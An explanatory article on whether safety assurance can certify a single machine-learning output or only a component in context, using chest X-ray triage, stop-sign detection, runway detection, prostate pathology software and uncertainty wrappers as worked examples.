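# Can safety assurance certify a single machine-learning output, or only a component in its context?

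## What a guarantee about a model says, and what its user needs to know

Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence in a stated claim about a system. Engineers apply it to aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and the software inside them. For a machine-learning model, a program that derives its behaviour from examples, the evidence is mostly statistics on how often the model errs over many cases in a stated setting. But the people and machines that rely on the model act on one answer at a time, and specialists disagree about how far such statistics can support a judgement about a single answer.

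Suppose a model sorts chest X-rays into those that are clear and those that need a doctor's attention. Its developers tested it on 10,000 scans kept out of training, and it labelled 9,800 (98%) correctly. A general practitioner (GP) now sends a patient with a stubborn cough for an X-ray, and the model labels the scan clear. If the test scans are a fair sample of those the model will be used on, the test shows that about two labels in a hundred will be wrong over a long run of such scans. But the GP wants to know whether this patient's label is wrong and, ultimately, whether it is safe to send the patient home.

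Even as a statement about the long run, the 98% figure is less informative than it looks. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 test scans show disease. That proportion is realistic for some uses. Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for breast screening, puts the share of normal mammograms at around 97%, so a program that called every mammogram clear would be right about 97% of the time. If the X-ray model's 200 errors are all false alarms, none of its clear labels is wrong. If they are all missed disease, the model finds only 100 of the 300 sick patients, and about one clear label in fifty is wrong.

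For this reason, researchers who test medical models usually report several rates. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial model in the background on 63,083 chest X-rays from five hospital sites in the United Kingdom. The model flagged 97% of the abnormal X-rays. It classified 12,422 X-rays as normal, and the radiologist's report agreed for 94% of these. Experts who reviewed the disagreements found 31 clinically significant misses, or 0.05% of all the X-rays in the trial. Among the 12,422 X-rays classified as normal, whose patients would have been reassured, the same 31 misses come to 0.25%, or one in 400. All of these figures are fair summaries of one trial, but the failure rates they suggest range from 0.05% to 6%, and none of them is about a particular patient.

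### What an assessor accepts

Certification is narrower than assurance, and means the formal acceptance, by an authority or assessor, that a product meets set requirements. It usually rests on more than one kind of evidence. For a new smart medical device, according to Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires an offline test of the model's reliability, a clinical trial of the whole product and proof of a sound engineering process. In many industries the developer assembles such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. "Certifying an output" is a looser expression that means giving a justified guarantee about that output, whether or not an authority is involved.

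The component is the part of the system that a developer can test and argue about. It consists of the trained model and its pre-processing and post-processing. For the X-ray model, this includes the software that prepares the image and the threshold that turns a numerical score into the word "clear". The choice of threshold can affect whether the tool catches a tumour. In a Danish study of 1,961 patients, which the Radiological Society of North America describes in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, researchers set one commercial tool to several levels of sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that it catches. Using the same model and image, the tool missed a 67-year-old woman's tumour, which looked like a patch of thickened lung lining, at the 98% setting but caught it at 99%.

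A safety claim also needs a context, meaning the assumed system, role, environment and hazards. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) set out AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for learned components. They hold that nobody can make a safety claim about such a component without a context. A hazard here is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. For example, a hazard exists when a GP has stopped looking for the cause of a cough and the cause is a tumour.

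A recent certificate shows how much a guarantee depends on context. Vara (2026) announced in September that its breast-screening product had received European certification to report mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. The certification covers organised population screening but not women who come to a clinic with symptoms, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. The company's largest study, of more than 460,000 women, compared ordinary double reading by radiologists with double reading supported by AI, MedTech Dive reported. In the newly certified role, no radiologist looks at the scans that the AI clears, so applying the study's results to that role requires a further argument that they carry over. Even if that argument is sound, the assessor accepted a product in a particular role, and the certificate contains no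 finding about any one woman's mammogram.

Her mammogram matters at the point of use, when a person or a system acts on one particular output. For the GP, this is when they decide to send the patient home. Under Vara's certificate, it is when the normal report goes out, and no doctor needs to be present.

### Why the requirements are error rates

Ordinary safety-critical software has a detailed specification of what the program must do, and testers can hold the code against it. No one can write the equivalent for "shows a tumour", at least not in terms of pixels. Developers of learned models therefore supply examples in place of the specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a full list of correct outputs infeasible for all but the most trivial applications, and then shows what becomes of the safety requirement. Ideally it would read

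$$\forall i \in I:\ A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)).$$

Here $I$ is the set of possible inputs, $A(i)$ means that input $i$ satisfies the assumptions about the setting, $M(i)$ is the component's output, and $G$ is the guarantee that the output must meet. In words, whenever the assumptions hold, the output is acceptable, on every single input. If anyone could establish that for the X-ray model, the GP's question about the label would have its answer. Nobody can, since the inputs are too many and the model does make mistakes. Burton's workable substitute is

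$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ \geq\ AC,$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability of meeting input $i$ in operation and $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable share of acceptable outputs. "Every input" has become "a large enough share of inputs", and with that change the individual case drops out of the requirement. There is a further weakness, which Burton concedes: for a complex setting no one knows $P$ exactly, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate that users will experience.

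In some systems, it matters little that a guarantee doesn't cover each individual case. Paterson and colleagues consider a camera component that must recognise stop signs for a self-driving car. They require it to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the video frames in which one stands within 80 metres, and to report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. The car can tolerate errors in five frames out of a hundred because it receives many frames of every sign and bases its decision on the sequence, whereas the GP's patient has only one scan.

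### Five claims that are easy to confuse

When someone calls the X-ray model safe or reliable, any of the following may be meant:

1. The average claim: the component errs rarely on average in its context.
2. The group claim: it errs rarely in situations of this kind.
3. The single-input claim: it is unlikely to err on this input.
4. The correctness claim: this output is correct.
5. The safe-action claim: acting on this output is safe.

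Test results like the 98% directly support the average claim, but the GP needs the safe-action claim. No claim on the list guarantees the next one, and the reasons differ from step to step.

Between the average claim and the group claim, the trouble is that errors can bunch. If one test scan in fifty comes from a mobile unit with an old detector, the model can mislabel every scan from that unit and still score 98%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the same warning about a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of the patients under 25, provided that the older ones make up the difference. Statisticians accordingly separate two sorts of guarantee. An average guarantee (they call it "marginal") holds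 over all cases taken together and may fail for some kinds of case. A conditional guarantee holds for a given group of cases or, at the limit, for one given input. Barber and colleagues define the two for predicted ranges of values. Carried over to a label, with $X$ for the scan, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{Y}(X)$ for the model's label, the average guarantee is

$$P\{\hat{Y}(X) = Y\} \geq 0.98$$

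and the conditional guarantee, at its limit, is

$$P\{\hat{Y}(X) = Y \mid X = x\} \geq 0.98 \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

Good results for a group do not show that a model is reliable for every member, because each patient belongs to many groups. The patient with the cough may be a woman, a smoker and over sixty, and the model may have a different error rate for each of those groups. Features of her scan can also affect the risk of error. In the British trial, most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapping lesions, so if her scan shows a faint shadow across a rib, the risk is probably higher than the error rate for her age group.

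The single-input claim is the hardest of the five to interpret. The patient's scan and the model's label for it are both fixed, and the label is either right or wrong, so it is not obvious where a probability could come in. In the definition that Barber and colleagues use, the recorded features stay fixed while the outcome varies, as it would across different patients with identical records. On that reading, a claim of low risk on this input is still about a population, though a very narrow one. The label on this particular scan can therefore be wrong even if the risk is one in a thousand, and a model no better than a coin toss will often label a scan correctly.

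A correct output can still lead to an unsafe action, and a wrong one may do no harm. In the Danish study, a radiologist graded each missed finding as critical, clinically significant or clinically insignificant, without knowing whether the tool or a colleague had missed it. A patient sent home with a scan wrongly labelled "clear" is not harmed if the missed finding is insignificant. The rest of the system may also prevent an error from causing harm. Kästner argues that engineers can build a safe system from unreliable components. A poor X-ray model, for example, does little damage if a radiologist reads every scan regardless. But the number of errors does not show how serious they are. At a suitable setting, the Danish tool made fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports did, yet its mistakes were on average more serious for the patient. Louis Lind Plesner, who led the study, attributed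 this to the radiologists taking the clinical situation into account, which the tool did not do.

A correct label can do harm too. If a tumour is too small to show on an X-ray, the label "clear" describes the scan accurately, but a GP who relies on it sends home a patient with cancer. In interviews for *Facilitating early diagnosis of lung cancer amongst primary care patients*, GPs worried that an X-ray taken too early can give doctor and patient a false sense of security. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* (Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,129 people in Leeds whose GP had requested a chest X-ray in the year before a diagnosis of lung cancer. For 17.7% of them, the first report, written without any AI, was negative. The median wait for a diagnosis was 204 days after a negative first report and 43 days after a positive one. Some of the tumours in the negative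 group may not yet have been visible, but the study could not establish how many.

It is less clear whether the delay hurt these patients. Bradley and colleagues found no evidence of a later stage at diagnosis or shorter survival in the group as a whole, but they caution that differences between the two sets of patients could hide an effect. *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, a systematic review, puts the sensitivity of the chest X-ray at 81% and recommends that a doctor who strongly suspects cancer not be reassured by a negative result.

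Part of the difficulty is that whether a label is correct depends on how the developers defined it. The label "clear" on the scan with the invisible tumour is right if it means "nothing abnormal is visible in this image", but wrong if it means "this patient has no lung cancer". The model's measured accuracy also changes with the definition, and a GP who sees only the word on the screen may not know which one applies.

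There are four competing views on how many of these claims assurance can support. The most cautious is that it can certify only a component in its context. A second view attaches an error bound to each output, for example by conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen average rate. A third uses a run-time monitor to decide which outputs to use, and a fourth relies on outputs that a separate procedure can check or prove. They disagree mainly about whether a statistical guarantee can hold for one case, what a reliable model entitles its user to believe about a single answer, and what happens when the model is a language model with no fixed task.

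## The view that only a component in its context can be assured

Engineers who take the most cautious view assure a component for a stated role in a stated system, rather than vouching for single outputs. They design the rest of the system to cope with the errors that remain. The University of York group that developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has worked out this approach in detail. AMLAS is meant mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers, not generative ones.

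### How AMLAS builds a safety case

Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages, which run alongside the model's development:

1. Scoping. Engineers describe the component's job, the system around it and the environment, and work out which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component. At this point the requirements make no mention of machine learning and would apply to any part that did the same job.
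2. Requirements. The engineers translate these into quantities that a developer can measure on a model. At least one must concern performance and one robustness, which is the ability to keep performing when inputs differ somewhat from the training data.
3. Data. The team argues that its data are relevant to the operating environment, complete in covering its conditions, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. It also collects a separate set for verification, independently of the model's developers.
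4. Learning. Developers train candidate models, log the reasons for their choices and select one with the help of internal tests.
5. Verification. Testers try the chosen model on the separate data, which they pick to be difficult but realistic. For some models they can add a mathematical proof that small changes to an input will not change the output.
6. Deployment. The team checks that the model still meets its requirements on the final hardware and inside the full system, and plans how to monitor it in service.

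Together the stages produce a tree of claims. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. Engineers split it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test result. With the top claim, they record the assumption that the analysis of the whole system gave the component the right requirements. If the analysts overlooked a hazard, the system can still be dangerous even if the model passes every test.

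The evidence also depends on the setting. In the stop-sign example, the training images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. The images include too little heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic examples. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

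### From a missed stop sign to an error rate

A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction and collide with another vehicle, and the detector's main requirement is derived from this hazard. The analysts decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this number by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles to get the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. They then use the camera's frame rate and the car's decision rule to work out how many frames the detector must find the sign in. The car's top speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road determine how far away the detector must find it.

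This is how the analysts arrive at the requirement of 95% of frames within 80 metres. They limit false detections to 1% because a car that stops for a nonexistent sign risks a collision from behind. If the detector puts a sign in the wrong place, the car may also respond to it wrongly. On a motorway, for example, it could stop abruptly on the main carriageway for a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at a junction. The detector must therefore place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

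Developers do not test these three requirements directly. They use mean average precision, a standard score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit the signs. Paterson and colleagues set the minimum at 0.90. The developers then have to show that a detector scoring 0.90 also meets all three requirements, because strength in one of the measures the score combines can make up for weakness in another.

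Having many frames of each sign would protect the car very well if the detector's misses were independent. At 30 miles an hour, a car takes about six seconds to cover 80 metres. With a camera that delivers ten frames a second, the detector gets about sixty looks at the sign. If it had an independent 5% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the probability of ten misses in a row would be

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

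or about one in 10 trillion.

But the misses are not independent. Successive frames show the same sign in almost the same conditions, and a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. Imagine that branches partly hide 4% of signs, and that the detector misses these in 90% of frames and all other signs in 1.4% of frames. Its overall miss rate is just under 5%, so it still meets the requirement. The probability of ten misses in a row is now

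$$0.04 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.96 \times 0.014^{10} \approx 0.014,$$

or about one sign in seventy. That is more than 100 billion times the earlier figure, for a detector with practically the same score per frame.

AMLAS partly addresses this problem. Its robustness requirement says the detector must score at least 0.90 across a list of conditions that includes rain, fog, glare, damage to the sign and obscuration of 10% or 50%, so a detector that failed on half-hidden signs would not pass. But a branch can cover half of a sign in many ways, and the detector may find one such sign in every frame and another in none. The list also doesn't cover a sign that is 80% hidden.

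A more direct remedy is to test on complete approaches to a sign and count how many signs the car fails to recognise in time, since the hazard analysis started from that quantity. The designers can also give the car a source of information that does not fail together with the camera. For example, branches do not affect a map that records the position of every stop sign.

### Estimating how often the component fails

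Two research groups have tried to estimate an overall failure probability for a learned component. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) start with a safety target for the whole system, such as being at least as safe as a human doing the same job. They break this target down into requirements for components using fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a system failure back to its possible causes. For a classifier, they estimate the probability that it will misclassify a random input.

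Their estimate combines two kinds of evidence. The operational profile describes how often different inputs occur in use, and local robustness evidence describes how the model behaves when an input changes slightly. In outline, the assessor divides the possible inputs into small regions and calculates

$$\text{probability of misclassification} = \sum_i p_i \lambda_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that an input comes from region $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that region that the model gets wrong. If 99% of inputs come from regions with an error rate of 0.1%, and the other 1% from regions with an error rate of 30%, the result is about 0.4%. Three quarters of the errors then come from the rare regions.

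Accuracy and robustness scores can each mislead when used alone. An ordinary accuracy score does not show whether a model that classifies a test image correctly would fail on one that is barely different. A robustness score averaged over the training data does not account for how often each kind of input will occur in use. Dong and colleagues also see no need to prove that a model never errs near a given input. They argue that every practical application has an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of error is below that level.

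In the safety argument, the local rates $\lambda_i$ are only terms in a sum, and the claim they support is about a random input rather than the one X-ray the GP wants to know about. The sum is also only as accurate as the operational profile, which nobody knows exactly, as Burton concedes about complex settings in general.

Aviation safety engineers already match the tolerable probability of a failure to its consequences. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, consider a camera component that detects the runway as an autonomous aircraft comes in to land. In their analysis, a wrong pitch reading could be catastrophic, so its probability may not exceed one in a billion per approach. The limit for failing to detect the runway is one in 10,000. The detector does not operate the controls, the aircraft also has satellite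 and radio guidance, and conventional software checks whether the detected runway makes geometric sense.

Even the looser limit is hard to demonstrate by counting failures. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure, but the real images that Durand and colleagues set aside for certification came from nine flights. They therefore also test the detector on simulated images, using an algorithm to search for the boundary between conditions in which the detector works and those in which it fails. From these tests they estimate the probability of failure across the whole operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which the component is meant to work, weighting each condition by how likely it is.

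For illustration, the algorithm was stopped after 33 rounds, at an estimated failure probability of 0.0058, which is 58 times the limit. The developer could then improve the model, or switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where in this example it would meet the limit. The second option would make the model acceptable by narrowing its context, without changing any of its weights.

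The estimate has two weak points. First, the simulated images must resemble what a real camera would see, which Durand and colleagues propose to check with flight tests. Second, each simulated test is a single position on an approach, while the limit applies to whole approaches, so comparing the two requires an assumption about how misses along one approach are related, as it does for the stop sign. Durand and colleagues note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regards an estimate of failure probability as necessary but not sufficient. They conclude that safety is "an emergent system property, not a component property".

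### When a correct classification is a hazard

A hospital deployment shows how much safety can depend on things other than whether the model is right. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analysed software that helps pathologists examine prostate biopsies. The software, made by Paige, was on trial at three National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the Articulate Pro project. It classifies each digitised tissue slide as benign or suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it also marks the spot most likely to contain cancer, produces a map that fades out the tissue it classes as harmless, and proposes a grade for the tumour.

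A team of clinicians, machine-learning specialists and safety engineers went through the laboratory's workflow and considered how each piece of information could go missing, arrive late or be wrong. They identified eight hazards. Two are misclassifications of a slide (a missed cancer and a false alarm), and one is a delay. In the other five, the software correctly classifies the slide as cancerous, but another part of its output is wrong or disputed.

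One of these five hazards is an "under-annotated" tissue map, which marks some of the tumour but not all of it. The software calculates the length and percentage of tumour from the map, so these figures may be too low. Doctors use the extent of the tumour, among other things, to judge whether a patient is suitable for surveillance. The team rated the risk as minor because it thought the error unlikely and any injury recoverable. Paterson and colleagues cite this hazard as one that was found only in deployment. Jia and colleagues describe it more modestly as a refinement of a general hazard already in the developer's log, false measurement or grading of the cancer.

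An earlier study of the same software reported a more worrying case. A pathologist had correctly judged a slide to be cancerous, and the software agreed but marked a benign spot. After seeing this output, the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign, so a correct classification contributed to a wrong diagnosis. The version in that study had no tissue map, which Jia and colleagues regard as a safeguard because it draws attention to other suspicious areas. During the trial, the software again marked a benign spot on a cancerous slide, but this time the map showed the tumour.

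Another danger arose because one of the trusts had rules that did not allow the software access to patients' identities. The trust's staff had to strip these from the slides and attach the results to the right patients afterwards. A mix-up at that step could give one patient the correct result for another patient's tissue, a danger that no test of the model could have revealed. The trust's IT specialists reduced the risk with a link that opens the software's results from within the patient's own record.

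Errors can also be harmless. The software wrongly flagged one patient's benign slide as cancerous, but another sample from that patient contained cancer, so the overall diagnosis was unaffected.

The safety case is limited evidence. Its risk ratings are the team's own judgements, because the trial had not yet produced enough data to calculate how often each hazard occurs. Two of the seven authors also worked for Paige at the time. In July 2026, the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) announced the findings of the trial, Articulate Pro, and presented them as evidence that such software can be used safely in NHS laboratories.

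### What regulators approve

Regulatory practice is largely consistent with the cautious view. Authorities and standards bodies deal with products and components in stated uses, and none of the schemes below provides for approving a single output.

In aviation, the main European rules for machine learning are still in draft. Developers currently work from EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also drafted guidance on advanced automation,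 in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Comments on that draft were due by 12 August 2026.

Under this framework, approval covers a system together with its learned component. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says applicants must show that the system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions, and that their data represent those conditions. The learned component also needs its own operational design domain (ODD). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers developers a way to define one, on the grounds that EASA's guidance does not explain how.

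EASA suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the incoming data, cyber threats and misuse once the system is approved and in service. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has drawn on EASA's earlier guidance for a draft special condition on machine-learning systems, which it put out for consultation in *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*.

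EASA's conference paper also contains an exception for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need formal qualification, so checking every output can take the place of evidence about the component. If people rely on the outputs in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

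The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It deals with AI components as parts of a vehicle. Carmakers can use it to structure their safety arguments, but it is not an approval. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

Medical regulators approve a product for an intended use, which can differ between countries. According to Jia and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Paige's detection module only as a second reader, which pathologists consult after reaching their own judgement. The module's British and European regulatory marks also allow pathologists to consult it while reading the slide. Paige's grading module had both marks but no FDA approval.

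Jia and colleagues wrote that every AI device regulators had cleared by then was an aid to a human decision. Vara's certificate covers reporting without a radiologist, but it also applies to a product in a defined role.

Hospitals have their own duties once a product is on the market. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires a safety case for health IT systems, and the NHS has a healthcare supplement to AMLAS. The hospital that Jia and colleagues describe validated Paige's software locally and got approval from the department and the trust before using it, and then had to keep monitoring it. Jia and colleagues would like regulators to add a second approval stage for each deployment, because a developer cannot foresee how every hospital works.

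The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it puts a medical device that contains AI in this class if the device already needs an outside assessment. The EU has since narrowed the Act in other areas. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took machinery and its AI safety components out of the rules that apply directly. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery. The EU Council gave final approval to the changes in June 2026, according to *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026).

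Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift truck that should brake by itself before a collision. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise a person, and the truck does not brake. Nobody kept a record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or something else was at fault. A duty to keep such records would help investigators explain a single wrong output afterwards, but the driver still would not know beforehand which outputs to trust.

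### The doctor who has only one scan

An obvious objection to the cautious view is that the GP has only one scan per patient, while the self-driving car has a sequence of frames. Using several frames might make the car's overall error rate far lower than its error rate per frame, but the GP has no further scans to lower the error rate per patient in this way.

Defenders can reply that the surrounding system must then supply the safeguard, as it does in the prostate laboratory. Clinicians there take several samples from different parts of the prostate, and technicians cut three sections from each block of tissue. If the software misses cancer on one slide, it may still find it on another. A pathologist makes the final diagnosis and can order further staining in a doubtful case. The software's result stays hidden until the pathologist clicks a button, so the pathologist can first judge the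 slide independently.

The view is still useful when there is only one scan. A clinic that uses the X-ray model could build in similar protection by having a radiologist read the scans that the model labels clear. The GP could also see the patient again if the cough persists, or order a more sensitive scan if the symptoms are worrying despite the label. If no adequate safeguard is available, the assessor can demand a much lower error rate or refuse to approve the model for that role.

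Showing that a safeguard works requires separate evidence. Jia and colleagues write that clinicians are highly effective at preventing harm from reaching patients, but they had no data on how well the pathologists in the trial caught the software's errors. They also warn that pathologists may examine slides less critically after seeing the software be right many times. In aviation, EASA similarly cautions that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

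Safeguards can also fail on the same cases as the model. If the X-ray model and a radiologist each miss one cancer in ten, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But if both overlook the same faint tumours, they still miss close to one in ten. This is a realistic worry for chest X-rays, since most of the findings that the model in the British trial missed were subtle or overlapped other structures. A follow-up appointment avoids this problem better, because a worsening cough does not depend on how visible the tumour was in the first image, but it comes later.

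The same reasoning makes approval for use without a doctor much more demanding. If no radiologist reads the scans that a program clears, the developer can't rely on a radiologist to catch what the program misses, and must show that the program's own error rate and the remaining safeguards are good enough. In breast screening, one such safeguard is the next routine mammogram, but a cancer may have grown by then.

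Even with a well-designed pathway, the GP cannot tell whether this patient's label is correct. The assessor can establish how often patients come to harm when doctors use the model with the follow-up appointment and the other safeguards, and can judge that rate acceptable. The GP may then have good reason to follow the pathway and send the patient home, knowing that a small proportion of patients sent home with a clear label have cancer.

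## The view that each output can carry its own error bound

A GP who follows an approved pathway treats every clear label alike, although the model is probably wrong more often about blurred scans than about sharp ones. Supporters of a second view want each label to come with its own upper limit on the probability that it is wrong.

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, have developed this idea for safety-critical systems as the "uncertainty wrapper". A wrapper is a separate model that gives each of a component's outputs an error bound without needing access to the component's inner workings. The institute's project description, *UncertAInty*, explains that uncertainty needs measuring because "individual results cannot be guaranteed" with systems that learn from data. Kläs and Sembach introduced the wrapper in 2019 and promised "case-individual" uncertainty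 estimates. The wrapper calculates each estimate from a group of similar cases.

### How a wrapper arrives at its number

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes the parts of a wrapper. Developers first list the facts that can show whether an input is outside the intended use, such as the car's position for a traffic-sign reader meant for Germany. For the X-ray model, these could be the patient's age or the type of machine. A scope model then uses these facts to estimate the probability that the current input is outside the intended use.

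The developers then list quality factors, which are conditions that make an input harder for the component to handle even within the intended use. Examples include rain, darkness and a dirty lens for a camera, and blur or underexposure for an X-ray. A sensor can measure these factors, or another learned model can estimate them, such as one trained to recognise rain. The developers run the component on labelled cases and note which answers are wrong. An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the quality factors that separates cases with many errors from cases with few. Each path through the questions ends in a "leaf", a group of cases with a similar chance of error.

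Error rates estimated from the data used to grow the tree would be too low, so the developers use calibration data, which are labelled cases that they have kept out of training. They sort these cases into the leaves, count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper limit on its true error rate at a chosen confidence level.

When the system is in use, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current input, looks up its limit and combines it with the probability that the input is out of scope. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give a cautious formula for combining the two in a safety case. Nobody can test a fair sample of everything outside the intended use, so they count every out-of-scope input as a failure. If $u$ is the limit for inputs in scope and $q$ the probability of being out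 of scope, the combined limit is

$$u(1-q) + q.$$

With $u$ at 0.92% and $q$ at 0.05%, it comes to about 0.97%.

The error bound can differ widely between outputs that look the same. A diagram in Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* shows a sign reader reporting a speed limit of 50 in three situations. The wrapper's error bounds, at 99.99% confidence, are 0.2%, 1.7% and 100%. The 100% bound means that there are no grounds for expecting the answer to be right, though it may be.

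A system can use an output's error bound for more than accepting or rejecting the output. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) consider a vehicle that follows another closely and uses a learned model to estimate how well the road grips the leader's tyres. More grip lets the leader brake harder, so the dangerous error is to underestimate it. In the simplest design, the follower ignores the estimate whenever the error bound exceeds a threshold, and assumes the highest possible grip. In another, the model supplies an error bound for every possible grip value, and the follower picks a value high enough for the bound to be acceptable, so it keeps a longer distance when the model is less certain. Two further designs adjust the threshold to the situation, since a collision at low speed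 does less harm.

### How much data a limit needs

The calculation is simplest for a leaf in which the component made no mistakes. Suppose that $n$ calibration cases fall into the leaf and the component gets all of them right. If its true error rate there were $p$, the probability of this perfect record would be $(1-p)^n$, provided that the cases are independent. The developers look for the largest $p$ at which the record would still have a probability of at least $c$, where $c$ is 1 minus the confidence level. The answer is

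$$p_{\max} = 1 - c^{1/n}.$$

At 99% confidence, $c$ is 0.01, and 500 error-free cases give a limit of about 0.92%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 46,050 error-free cases. The same formula at 95% confidence gives the 30,000 approaches that testers would need for the runway detector.

The 99% confidence is a property of the procedure. If the developers repeated the calibration many times with fresh data, the calculated limit would be at or above the true error rate at least 99 times in 100. A wrapper with 100 leaves can therefore have, on average, one leaf whose limit is too low, and no one can tell which. To be 99% confident in all 100 limits at once, the developers can require 99.99% confidence for each. This raises the limit for 500 error-free cases from 0.92% to 1.8%.

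A tree with more leaves describes each case more closely but has less data for each limit. If the X-ray model labels 8,000 calibration scans without error and the developers treat the scans as one group, the limit at 99% confidence is 0.058%. With 16 leaves of 500 scans, the limit is 0.92% in each leaf, and with 160 leaves of 50 scans it is 8.8%. The GP would see a limit about 150 times higher with 160 leaves than with one group, although the model made no errors in either case.

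Splitting the data is still worthwhile when errors are concentrated in one group of cases. Suppose that all 200 errors in the 10,000 test scans come from a mobile unit with an old detector, which supplied only those 200 scans. Without a split, every scan has a limit of just under 2.4%. If the tree separates the mobile unit from the rest, the limit falls to 0.047% for the other 9,800 scans and rises to 100% for the mobile unit's scans. The GP learns far more from the same data. But the tree can separate the unit only if the developers recorded the detector, or something correlated with it, as a quality factor.

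The tree gives different uncertainty estimates to cases just on either side of each split. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, a wrapper estimates the uncertainty about a detected pedestrian as 16% at a distance of 11.450 metres and 43% at 11.451. They tried five methods of smoothing such jumps, using about two million cases from a driving simulator. All five made the changes more gradual, but they were harder to interpret than the plain tree and needed more computation. None estimated the error rates as well as the plain tree in the overall rating.

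Both numbers can be statistically correct, since the detector may be wrong about 16% of the pedestrians in the first leaf and 43% of those in the second. But one millimetre can't change the risk that much, so at least one of the numbers is a poor estimate for a pedestrian at the boundary. A wrapper's limit is therefore a claim about the group of inputs in a leaf. Adding leaves makes each group smaller, but it can't turn the limit into a claim about one input. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can give an informative guarantee for every single input without assumptions about the data.

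### Traffic signs and blood cells

Published trials of wrappers show what the method can do and how easily a large data set can mislead. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) used 1,307 series of German camera images, each showing one traffic sign as a car approaches it. They added realistic rain, haze, motion blur and six other defects to the images. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing, with ten images from each series in the last two groups.

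The classifier was wrong 7.89% of the time when it judged each image alone. A majority vote over the images so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The wrapper then had to supply a limit for the vote rather than for a single image. Multiplying the limits for the individual images would be correct if the errors were independent, but it badly understated the risk because the same dirt or backlight affects one image after another.

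The tree instead used extra factors, such as the share of earlier answers that agreed with the vote. With these, the wrapper gave 65.9% of cases its lowest limit, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. The single-image wrapper's lowest limit was more than twice as high and covered about half as many cases.

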